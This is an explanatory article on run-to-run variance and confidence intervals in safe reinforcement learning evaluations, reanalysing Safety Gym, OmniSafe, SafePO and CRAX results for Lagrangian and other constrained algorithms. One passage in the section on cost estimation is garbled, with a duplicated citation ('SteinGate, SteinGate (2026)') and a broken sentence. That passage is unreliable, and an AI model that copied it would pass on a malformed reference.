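# Seed variance and confidence intervals in safe reinforcement learning evaluations

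## What a safe reinforcement learning result measures and where its spread comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, the position and speed of a simulated robot), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts undesirable events such as entering a hazard zone or exceeding a speed limit. The aim is to get as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit.

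A typical result in safe reinforcement learning consists of an average reward and an average cost, each followed by a "plus or minus" figure. Repeating the experiment would change both averages, and whether an improvement over an older method is meaningful depends on how much they would change.

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. As Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set it out, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution of start states, a reward and a non-negative cost for every step, a maximum episode length and a cost limit d. An episode is one pass from a start state to the end. Write R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost. A policy π then has an expected reward J_R(π) = E[R] and an expected cost J_C(π) = E[C], and the problem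 is:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many algorithms handle the constraint with a multiplier λ. They maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) and raise λ while the estimated cost exceeds d.

Tetteh and Fleming use Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and the cost limit d is 25. In the locomotion tasks, a step has a cost of one if the robot moves too fast and zero otherwise, so the limit allows an average of 25 speeding steps per episode. In the navigation tasks, the cost of a step is the number of rules the robot breaks at that step. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors, keeps the limit of 25 but grades some of the costs, for instance by how deep the robot has gone into a hazard.

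Researchers can't compute J_R and J_C exactly for a neural network policy, so they estimate them. They train the algorithm from scratch several times, giving each run its own seed, the number that starts its random number generators. They then test each trained policy over a number of evaluation episodes and average the reward and cost totals. Tomilin and colleagues trained ten runs of 500 million steps each, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, and called a policy safe when its mean cost was below 25. Tetteh and Fleming used three runs for most of their algorithms and tested each over 100 episodes.

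### Sources of randomness

Training is random in several ways. The network starts with random weights, the agent explores by trying random actions, and the learning algorithm updates the network on minibatches, which are small random samples of past experience. The environment's layout or its response to actions may also be random. Graphics processors can perform the same additions in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

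Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these sources by first removing all of them. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns Atari games from the screen image, with seeded random draws and deterministic processor arithmetic. Five runs on the game Breakout then gave identical results. Next they let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each, and divided the standard deviation of the final score by the mean. This ratio was 44% when only the initial weights varied, 17% for exploration and 7% for minibatches. With every seed fixed, rounding on the graphics processor still produced 12%. A randomised version of the game gave 38%, though scores there were far lower. Five runs are few for estimating a standard deviation, so the ranking of these sources is uncertain. The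 results do show that a very small difference can grow, because an agent's early actions determine the data from which it learns later.

The same program with the same seeds also produced different learning curves on two machines with different graphics processors, operating systems and library versions, so fixing the seed does not guarantee that a run can be reproduced.

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested whether some initial weights are simply lucky. On five robot-control tasks, they started pairs of runs from the same initial weights and the same first experience and left everything else to chance. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. This is consistent with the Breakout result, because any single source of randomness can drive runs apart even when another is held fixed. In their walking task, a few of the 40 runs never learned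 at all, and those runs supplied most of the variance. The cause was an instability in the network, and a handful of fixes cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by a factor of more than three. The spread between runs therefore depends on the algorithm and the task, so no single number of runs can be right for every study.

Testing adds its own randomness. In Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation, each episode starts in a new, randomly drawn layout. Many policies also choose their actions at random, though testers can use the mean action instead, as Tetteh and Fleming did. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) treat a score as a random variable that depends on chance events in both training and testing. They also vary the algorithm's settings, over roughly 27,000 runs. Most studies keep the settings fixed, so their confidence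 intervals apply only to those settings.

### The variance of a reported mean

Suppose a study trains n runs and plays m evaluation episodes with each. The score of episode j in run i splits into three parts:

score = μ + a_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the algorithm's true mean over all possible seeds, a_i is the difference between run i's true mean and μ, and e_ij is the difference between the result of episode j in run i and that run's true mean. The between-run variance B is the variance of the a_i, and the within-run variance W is the average variance of the e_ij within a run.

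Now average the m episodes of one run. The term a_i is the same in all of them, so averaging leaves it untouched, while the variance of the episode term falls to W/m. The cross term between the two is zero, because the e_ij average out to zero whatever the run. The mean score of one run therefore has variance B + W/m. Averaging over n independent runs divides the whole by n:

variance of the reported mean = B/n + W/(nm).

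Bjorck and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix and estimate both variances for their five tasks. The noisiest episodes are in reacher, a task where a jointed arm has to touch a target. B was about 35,200 there and W was about 176,200, five times as large, so reacher is the task where extra episodes should have the best chance of making up for missing runs. Putting those estimates into the formula gives the following.

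| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard deviation of the reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 72.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60.8 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 59.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 51.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 23.0 |

Ten times as many episodes reduce the uncertainty by about a sixth, and no number of episodes gets it below 59.4, because B/n does not contain m. Adding ten runs does better than that with only 100 more episodes. In the walking task, where W is much smaller than B, going from ten episodes to a hundred changes the uncertainty by about a tenth of one percent. Studies tend to use many episodes and few runs because a run usually takes far more computation than an episode.

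To compute the uncertainty of a mean, it is enough to take one average per run, measure the variance of those n averages and divide by n. This doesn't require separate estimates of B and W, because the variance of the run averages is already B + W/m. Pooling all nm episodes as if they were independent is a mistake. For ten reacher runs of 100 episodes, it would give an uncertainty of about 14.5 instead of 60.8.

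Using a fixed set of test layouts adds another source of uncertainty. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 30 runs of each of two small networks on a grid-world task, tested all of them on the same 64 maps and replayed each final policy three times. Noise from the test episodes made up only 16% of the variance between runs' scores for one network and 37% for the other. The rest came from real differences between the trained policies, which more testing cannot remove. Some maps were also harder than others for every run, and the uncertainty this causes shrinks only with more maps. It cancels when two algorithms are compared on the same maps, but remains in any claim about new maps. For the weaker network, Reveron-Fonseca's variance estimates imply an uncertainty of more than seven percentage points either way from the choice of 64 maps alone, however many runs there are.

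### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Three quantities commonly follow a "±" sign. The standard deviation, s, describes how far individual run averages lie from their mean. More runs make it more accurate but do not make it smaller. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how much the mean would vary across repeats of the whole study, and it shrinks as the number of runs n grows. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

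For a mean over few runs the common choice is the Student t interval, which Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give as

mean ± t × s/√n, where s² = (sum of squared deviations from the mean)/(n − 1).

The multiplier t is larger when n is small, because s is then a rough estimate too. For a 95% interval, t is 4.303 with three runs, 2.262 with ten and 1.962 with a thousand, which is close to the 1.96 of the normal distribution.

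Take five runs whose mean costs are 12, 18, 21, 27 and 42, with a limit of 25. Their mean is 24.

| What follows the ± sign | Printed result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 24 ± 5.1 | 18.9 to 29.1 |
| 95% interval with the multiplier 1.96 | 24 ± 10.0 | 14.0 to 34.0 |
| Standard deviation | 24 ± 11.4 | 12.6 to 35.4 |
| 95% Student t interval (multiplier 2.776) | 24 ± 14.2 | 9.8 to 38.2 |

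Every row uses the same data, yet the half-width, the distance from the centre to either end, nearly triples from top to bottom. A reader who mistakes the standard error for a 95% interval will be far too confident, because with five normally distributed runs that band contains the true mean only about 63% of the time. The order of the intervals by width also depends on the number of runs. The half-width of the t interval is about 2.5 times the standard deviation with three runs and about 0.7 times with ten.

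A single figure can report spread in more than one way. In one figure from *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the error bars on computation times are standard deviations, while the shaded bands around the adjacent training curves are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs. The caption explains which is which. A "±" value is close to useless without such an explanation and the sample size, n.

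The standard deviation is useful to someone who plans to train and deploy a single policy, but the five individual results are better, since two of the five runs above broke the limit although the average met it. Someone comparing two algorithms needs the confidence interval.

The t interval assumes that run averages are roughly normally distributed, but often they are not. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with deep Q-learning on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Most agents scored near −450 and some near −250, so the mean of −425 describes neither group well. Two questions need separate treatment: how often such intervals contain the true value when there are few runs, and whether resampling methods such as the bootstrap do better.

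### Why cost is harder to estimate than reward

In most of these tasks, reward accumulates in small amounts over the whole episode, from forward speed or progress towards a goal. Cost cannot fall below zero, and it may be zero in most episodes but very large in a few. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, attribute this long upper tail to cascades of violations, because a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a hazardous position during the next steps.

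Tetteh and Fleming measured how long the tail of episode costs is. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, policies from constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that restricts each update to keep within the cost limit, had a mean cost of 19, inside the limit of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That tenth accounts for nearly three quarters of all the cost, and the other nine tenths average below 6. On the harder PointGoal2, one run of another algorithm had a mean of 51 and a worst-tenth average of 455, so almost 90% of its cost came from the worst tenth. Not every result is this concentrated. On PointGoal1, the second algorithm's worst tenth held only about a quarter of the total.

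When so much of the mean comes from a few episodes, the estimate depends on how many of them appear in the test. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten, which gives a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. If the bad episodes cost 300 each instead, the true mean is 30, above the limit of 25. If each episode independently has a one in ten chance of being bad, a test of ten episodes will contain no bad ones with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the measured cost will then be zero. With 100 episodes, the measured mean still falls below 25 in about 32% of tests. Reducing that error rate to about 4% takes around a thousand episodes. These figures are for a single trained policy and don't include differences between runs.

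More often than not, a small sample of such costs misses part of the tail, so its mean is too low. The few samples that include too much of the tail have means that are far too high. Li and colleagues describe a related danger in training, where a learned cost model with a symmetric distribution underestimates the mean and the algorithm accepts an unsafe policy as safe.

The t interval works poorly for distributions with this shape. Three runs with mean costs of 2, 4 and 30 have a mean of 12 and a 95% t interval from about −27 to 51. The interval includes negative costs, which are impossible, and it is symmetric even though almost all of the real uncertainty is on the upper side.

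Even a perfect estimate of the mean would leave something out. *SteinGate*, *SteinGate* (2026)

One method limits the tail of the cost distribution because a limit on average cost lets many safe episodes offset a rare catastrophe.

Finally, researchers judge cost against a threshold. In their summary table, for example, Tomilin and colleagues count the environments in which each algorithm's mean cost stayed below 25, and credit an algorithm with the best reward only in environments where it met that limit. With this threshold, an error of two points can make an unsafe algorithm with a cost of 26 appear safe at 24, whereas an error of two points in a reward estimate matters only if a rival algorithm's reward is about that close.

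Reveron-Fonseca's study shows how much noise a cut-off can add, although the cut-off was for learning, not safety. The study counted a run as having learned the task if its success rate reached a set level at two consecutive checks. Evaluation noise made up an estimated 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no verdict, and replaying the same saved policies with new random draws changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Evaluating each run three times instead of once halved the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point difference in verdicts, from 93 to 46, but for the plain success rate the number fell only from 11 to 9.

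## Safety Gym and OmniSafe: ranking algorithms on three to five runs

Before the first large safe reinforcement learning benchmark came out, researchers already knew that a handful of runs could mislead them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run, changing only the seed. The algorithm was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms.

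A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between groups that don't really differ, as these didn't. The experiment shows that a misleading split can happen but not how often, and the p-value is not a good estimate of that frequency. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most extreme division has a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%, which is five times the reported p-value. A single test on ten runs with t = −9.09 would give a p-value near 0.00002, so the reported t and p are evidently averages over many tests along the curve.

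The experiment mattered because many papers relied on few runs. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues list, four used three to five runs, one used between three and nine, and two reported only their best runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), which retells the experiment, simplifies this to five seeds or fewer in every paper. Reporting only the best runs is worse than using few runs because it biases the result upward. If scores are normally distributed, the mean of the best two runs out of five is, on average, about 0.83 standard deviations above the algorithm's true mean, so an algorithm can appear to beat an identical copy of itself.

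In the 2017 study's five-run comparisons, even a large gap between two algorithms could be weak evidence that one was better. On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged 5,037, 30% higher than ACKTR's 3,888, yet the t-test gave p = 0.10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents sensitivity to seeds as part of a reproducibility crisis, although it wrongly states that the 2017 study tested TD3 and SAC, which date from 2018.

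### Safety Gym's metrics and ranking rule

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. Its 18 environments with safety constraints combine three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two difficulty levels. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the paper's experiments used a cost limit of 25, as in Safety-Gymnasium, but the cost of each step is at most one, however many rules the robot breaks.

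The Safety Gym experiments covered five algorithms, with three runs of each per environment. Two of them, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), ignore the cost. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add the Lagrange multiplier λ to these algorithms. The fifth was constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

The protocol's three metrics are the average reward per episode, J_R, the average cost per episode, J_C, and the cost rate, ρ. The cost rate is the total cost over training divided by the total number of steps, and it measures how much harm the agent does while it learns. A cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to an average cost of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues concede that ρ can't distinguish a steady training run from one that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour.

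Rewards and costs have different scales in different environments, so they divide each metric by the value that plain PPO reached in the same environment:

normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

A violation of 0 means the run met the limit, and a violation of 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. Results are then averaged over environments and seeds. The summary for all 18 environments has no intervals or standard deviations.

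| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Ray and colleagues rank every trained agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their rewards. Among agents that satisfy it, one dominates another if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. CPO ranks last of the three under this method, even though its return is more than twice that of either Lagrangian algorithm.

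That ranking of CPO is probably right. Each row averages 54 runs, and CPO violated the constraint in virtually all of the environments. Luck in three runs could explain a failure in one environment, but is unlikely to explain failures in nearly all of them. The result was surprising at the time because the paper that introduced CPO had found the opposite.

The order of the two Lagrangian algorithms is far less certain. Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate, so neither dominates. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments for people with less computing power. On that set, TRPO-Lagrangian has both the higher return (0.565 against 0.380) and the lower cost rate (0.322 against 0.323), so it dominates. That result depends on a cost-rate difference of 0.001 between averages of 18 runs each, and we can't tell from the table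 whether it would hold up in a repeat.

When comparing algorithms rather than single agents, the rule is less strict and requires an average violation of zero "(or within noise of zero)". The allowance for noise is sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of the noise, which the summary table doesn't contain. Exactly zero is also an odd target for an average, because the max in the formula counts a run that ends below the limit as zero, so it can't offset a run that ends above it. Three runs with costs of 20, 25 and 30 have a mean of exactly 25, which meets the limit, but their average excess is 1.7. An algorithm whose true cost is exactly at the limit will show a positive violation in almost any experiment, and the more its runs vary, the larger that violation will be.

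### From a noisy mean to a verdict

The strict form of the rule is easy to apply to any table of mean costs, and readers tend to do so even when the table has no ranking. One widely available table comes from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms that Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed at Peking University. The library's *On-Policy Algorithms* documentation page reproduces the results on 14 tasks, all with a cost limit of 25.

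In SafetyCarGoal1, a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The table below shows five of the algorithms. PPOLag and TRPOLag are OmniSafe's names for the two Lagrangian algorithms, RCPO also uses a Lagrange multiplier, and PCPO is a variant of CPO. The reward and cost columns come from OmniSafe. The interval is a 95% t interval for the mean cost, assuming the "±" is the standard deviation of five run averages.

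| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | 95% interval for mean cost | Verdict from the mean | Verdict from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 13.27 ± 9.26 | 21.72 ± 32.06 | −18.1 to 61.5 | safe | undecided |
| RCPO | 18.71 ± 2.72 | 23.10 ± 12.57 | 7.5 to 38.7 | safe | undecided |
| TRPOLag | 27.04 ± 1.82 | 26.80 ± 5.64 | 19.8 to 33.8 | unsafe | undecided |
| PCPO | 21.56 ± 2.87 | 38.42 ± 8.36 | 28.0 to 48.8 | unsafe | unsafe |
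| CPO | 25.52 ± 2.65 | 43.32 ± 14.35 | 25.5 to 61.1 | unsafe | unsafe |

With five runs the half-width is 1.24 times the standard deviation, which gives about 39.8 for PPOLag and about 7.0 for TRPOLag.

The cost limit of 25 is well inside both algorithms' confidence intervals, so these runs don't show whether PPOLag or TRPOLag is safe. Judged by the means alone, PPOLag is safe and TRPOLag is unsafe, so PPOLag ranks higher even though it earns half the reward. If TRPOLag's true mean cost were exactly 25, about a quarter of repeated studies would still measure a mean of 26.80 or more. If PPOLag's true mean cost were exactly 25, about four in ten would measure 21.72 or less, so its measured mean of 21.72 is almost no evidence that it meets the limit.

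A direct comparison of the two algorithms doesn't establish which has the lower cost either. TRPOLag's mean cost is 5.1 higher, but a 95% interval for that difference, allowing for unequal variances, runs from about −34 to 45. The data do support the conclusion that TRPOLag earns more reward, since the difference is 13.8, with an interval from about 2.4 to 25.2. The ranking rule orders the pair by cost instead, although the data don't support a difference in cost.

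PPOLag's huge standard deviation also suggests that its mean doesn't describe a typical run. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean requires very uneven results. For example, five runs with costs of about 7, 7, 7, 7 and 79 would produce the printed figures. If each new run had a one in five chance of a cost near 79, a repeat of the study would contain two or more such runs 26% of the time, giving a mean of at least 36 and the opposite verdict. Another 33% of repeats would contain no such runs, and the algorithm would look extremely safe.

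CPO and PCPO appear to exceed the limit, though the lower end of CPO's interval is only half a point above it. Five runs are enough to detect a breach that is large compared with the spread between runs.

Lagrangian algorithms tend to produce the close cases because they adjust λ to steer the cost towards 25 whatever the task. When they work as intended, their true costs end up so near 25 that a verdict based on the sample mean is close to a coin toss.

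### What OmniSafe's "±" covers

Everything so far assumes that the "±" is the standard deviation across five runs, but no note under the safe-algorithm table confirms this. The caption of a neighbouring table, for algorithms without constraints, describes its figures as means and standard deviations from "10 assessment iterations encompassing multiple random seeds". The example script on the same page lists five seeds, but only for the velocity tasks. According to OmniSafe's *Experiment Grid*, the library's evaluation function plays ten episodes by default, so an "assessment iteration" is probably one evaluation episode.

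The printed costs help check how many runs were averaged. In these navigation tasks an episode's cost is a whole number, so the average of 50 episodes must be a multiple of 0.02. All 24 navigation costs for PPOLag, TRPOLag and CPO are multiples of 0.02, which would happen by chance in about one in 17 million tables. This is consistent with five runs of ten episodes each. But a variant called CPPOPID has a cost of 48.43 on one task, which is a possible average for 30 episodes but not for 50. Some rows may therefore come from three runs, and the table doesn't mark them. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a companion page with a similar caption and the same five seeds in its script, may also include unmarked three-run results, since all nine of its costs on SafetyCarGoal1 fit averages over 30 episodes.

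Even when the number of episodes is known, it is unclear what the standard deviation measures. The standard deviation of n non-negative numbers with mean m is at most m√n, which it reaches when all but one of them are zero. On SafetyCarGoal1, the algorithm FOCOPS has a mean cost of 31.66 and a "±" of 93.51. The standard deviation of five run averages could not exceed 70.8, so the "±" must be calculated from more than five numbers. On another task, PPOSimmerPID has a mean of 12.36 and a "±" of 43.39, which requires at least 13 numbers. In these rows, the "±" most likely measures variation across individual episodes.

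On SafetyCarGoal1, plain PPO and plain TRPO have almost the same mean cost, 58.06 and 55.58, but PPO's "±" is 42.06, 3.3 times TRPO's 12.68. If the runs themselves hardly differ, averaging ten episodes reduces the spread by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. PPO may be the more erratic algorithm, or the PPO columns may give the spread of single episodes and the TRPO columns the spread of ten-episode averages. In the second case, the two numbers should not be compared.

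The choice changes the intervals for the two Lagrangian algorithms a good deal.

| What the "±" measures | PPOLag, mean 21.72 | TRPOLag, mean 26.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of five run averages | −18.1 to 61.5 | 19.8 to 33.8 |
| Spread of ten rounds, each averaging all runs | −1.2 to 44.7 | 22.8 to 30.8 |
| Spread of 50 episodes, if runs do not differ, analysed by run | 9.1 to 34.3 | 24.6 to 29.0 |
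| Spread of 50 episodes, pooled as if independent | 12.6 to 30.8 | 25.2 to 28.4 |

In the row for ten rounds, which follows the caption most literally, each round tests every trained policy once. Because every round uses the same policies, the spread between rounds doesn't reflect differences between runs. The interval therefore applies only to those policies and is too narrow for the algorithm as a whole.

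If the "±" covers single episodes, it mixes the between-run variance B with the within-run variance W. The variance of a run average is B + W/10, but the standard deviation alone doesn't show how much of the total is B and how much is W. The table's third row assumes the most favourable case, in which B is zero. If all the variance lies between runs, the intervals are about as wide as in the first row. The actual widths are between these two cases, and calculating them would require the five run averages.

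The limit of 25 lies inside every interval except TRPOLag's interval from pooling the 50 episodes, which is entirely above 25. A reader who mistakenly pooled the episodes would therefore declare a breach with 95% confidence, but that conclusion would hold only if the runs were interchangeable.

Two smaller complications could weaken these verdicts. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes a standard deviation. If OmniSafe's standard deviations were computed this way over five runs, the half-widths would grow from 39.8 and 7.0 to 44.5 and 7.8. If there were only three runs, the original half-widths would double to about 80 and 14.

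The difference between safe and unsafe can also be very small. On SafetyPointButton2, TRPOLag's mean cost is 25.10, just over the limit of 25. If the mean is taken over 50 episodes, the total cost is 1,255 in 50,000 steps, five points more than the 1,250 that would have passed.

### The same tasks in a second library

Training the algorithms again would test these verdicts better, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come close to doing so in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Many of the same researchers wrote a second library, SafePO, and ran it on several of the tasks in OmniSafe's table, with the same cost limit. They report results from "10 evaluation iterations using over 3 seeds". The tables divide each mean cost by the limit, so anything above 1.00 is a breach. They give no "±" figures, and each cell's shading shows only whether the algorithm complied.

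On SafetyCarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.39, TRPO-Lagrangian 1.09 and CPO 1.63, or costs of about 10, 27 and 41 in the original units. OmniSafe's results put the same algorithms within and over the cost limit, and its cost for TRPO-Lagrangian is similar. OpenAI's original code for the two Lagrangian algorithms, tested in the same paper, scored 0.52 and 1.04. This agreement between separate sets of runs is some evidence, and better evidence than any single table, that PPO-Lagrangian meets the limit on this task and TRPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeds it. However, another implementation of TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.91, which is within the limit.

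Other verdicts also changed between the two libraries, which share eight constrained algorithms and four navigation tasks (CarGoal1, CarButton1, PointGoal1 and PointButton1). In six of the 32 combinations of algorithm and task, the algorithm is within the limit in one library and above it in the other.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost ÷ limit, OmniSafe | Cost ÷ limit, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | CUP | 1.44 | 0.63 |
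| CarGoal1 | FOCOPS | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| CarButton1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.22 | 0.47 |
| PointGoal1 | RCPO | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| PointButton1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| PointButton1 | CPPO-PID | 1.18 | 0.84 |

Seed noise accounts for only part of this difference. The libraries implement the algorithms separately, and Henderson and colleagues had found that different implementations of one algorithm could perform very differently with the same settings. Whatever the cause, a reader who wants to know whether PPO-Lagrangian is safe on CarButton1 will find it at more than twice the limit in one table and less than half the limit in the other. The shading in the second table doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

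The meaning of "±" also varies across these libraries. In the sample output on SafePO's *Efficient Commands* page, FOCOPS has a cost of 26.0 ± 19.51 after one evaluation episode. A single episode has no spread, so the 19.51 presumably describes differences between trained policies.

### How many runs are customary

Safety Gym used three runs per environment in 2019, and that number is still common. The *Benchmarks* page of FSRL, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows curves averaged over three seeds. Tetteh and Fleming used three for most of their algorithms in 2026. The phrase "over 3 seeds" in the Safety-Gymnasium paper could mean exactly three or more than three. OmniSafe's scripts list five seeds. Tomilin and colleagues used ten runs for the main CRAX results, well above the usual number, and also examined what happens with up to twenty.

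Increasing the number of runs from three to five roughly halves the half-width of a t interval, from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.24, if the standard deviation stays the same. Five runs are still too few for close cases. If TRPOLag's true mean cost on SafetyCarGoal1 is 26.80 and its runs have a standard deviation of 5.64, it would take about 40 runs to shrink the half-width to the amount by which that mean exceeds the cost limit.

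Runs take a lot of compute, but Ray and colleagues could have divided theirs differently. Each run took 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo, so one seed on all 18 environments took 720 million steps per algorithm, 600 million of them for Doggo. One seed on the short slate of six environments takes 150 million. With the steps they used for three runs of the full suite, they could have trained 14 runs on each of the six environments. They would have learned about fewer tasks, but the half-width of the confidence interval would have been about 0.58 standard deviations, less than a quarter of its size with three runs.

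## CRAX: how intervals change from two runs to twenty

The number of runs a study can complete depends largely on the simulator's speed. Safety-Gymnasium simulates its robots on CPUs, and its speed levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second on the three tasks that Tomilin and colleagues timed. At those speeds, 500 million steps take between 7 and 46 hours. CRAX runs both the simulation and the learning on one GPU, where plain PPO finished 500 million steps of an arm-reaching task in 13 minutes.

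Tomilin and colleagues used some of that speed to study the effect of the number of runs. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and the cost limit was 25. In three of the tasks, a simple robot called Point has to reach goals (Point Goal), push a block into a goal (Point Push) or circle a fixed point (Point Circle). In two others, a humanoid has to move forward while keeping within a speed limit (Humanoid Velocity) or staying low (Humanoid Height). In the remaining three, a six-legged robot walks with some of its feet off the ground (Spider Lift), a two-legged robot steps around hazards (Walker Pathway) and a jointed arm reaches for a target (Reacher Reach).

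PPO, PPOLag and FOCOPS also appear in OmniSafe's tables. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward. PPOPID is a Lagrangian method whose multiplier λ also reacts to how fast the cost is changing. PPOSauté adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes. P3O raises a penalty for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. CRPO makes updates that increase reward when the current cost is within the limit, and updates that reduce cost when it is not.

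For each number of runs, Tomilin and colleagues computed the 95% confidence interval of the final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the mean. The half-width was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. They thought the interval narrowed little after five runs and chose ten runs for their main results. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with twenty runs.

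### What the t multiplier contributes

The half-width of a Student t interval is t × s/√n, where only the standard deviation s depends on the data. Dividing a published half-width by t/√n gives the standard deviation it implies.

| Runs | t/√n | Published half-width (% of mean) | Implied standard deviation (% of mean) | Half-width if the standard deviation were always 17.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
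| 2 | 8.98 | 90 | 10.0 | 159 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 40 | 16.1 | 44 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 22 | 17.7 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.72 | | | 13 |
| 20 | 0.47 | | | 8 |

Between two and five runs, the published half-width fell by a factor of 4.1. Over the same range, t/√n fell by a factor of 7.2, mostly because t drops from 12.7 to 2.8, but the implied standard deviation rose by about three quarters. The steep early part of the curve therefore comes from the t distribution and would appear in almost any experiment, so it isn't evidence that five runs are enough for safe reinforcement learning in particular.

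The low implied value at two runs is partly expected, because the standard deviation of two normally distributed results averages only about 80% of the true value and is too low about two times in three. Spider Lift may also distort the two-run figure. Its half-width was 382% with two runs, so if the 90% is a plain average over the eight tasks, Spider Lift contributes 48 of the 90 percentage points and the other seven tasks average 48%.

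This calculation assumes a t interval, although Tomilin and colleagues don't state their formula. The Spider Lift figure helps to identify it. For two runs with scores x and y, the standard error is |x − y|/2 and the mean is (x + y)/2. An interval with the normal multiplier of 1.96 therefore has a relative half-width of

1.96 × |x − y|/(x + y),

which can't exceed 196% if neither score is negative. A basic bootstrap interval can't extend beyond the two observed scores, so its limit is 100%. A t interval can reach 1,271%. The value of 382% thus points to a t interval, with one loophole: Spider Lift subtracts a penalty for large actions, so a run can have a negative reward, and a mean close to zero makes any percentage large. The overall curve supports the same conclusion. With the normal multiplier and a constant standard deviation, the half-width would have fallen by only 37% between two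 and five runs, but it fell by 76%.

Dividing an interval's half-width by the mean inflates the percentage when the mean is near zero. On Spider Lift, PPO had a mean reward of 16.8 and FOCOPS had a mean of 0.4. A half-width of one point would be 6% of PPO's mean and 250% of FOCOPS's, although the absolute uncertainty is the same.

### Runs that happen to agree

On Reacher Reach and Point Push, three runs gave a narrower interval than twenty. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement between the first runs. An interval from three runs multiplies the standard deviation by a larger number, so it could be narrower only if the standard deviation of the first three runs was less than 19% of that of all twenty. Three normally distributed scores agree that closely about 3.5% of the time, and only about 3% of studies with eight tasks would see such agreement on two or more of them.

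Tomilin and colleagues report that the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy, and they say this is why the intervals on the hardest tasks stay wide. A small number of runs can easily miss these failures.

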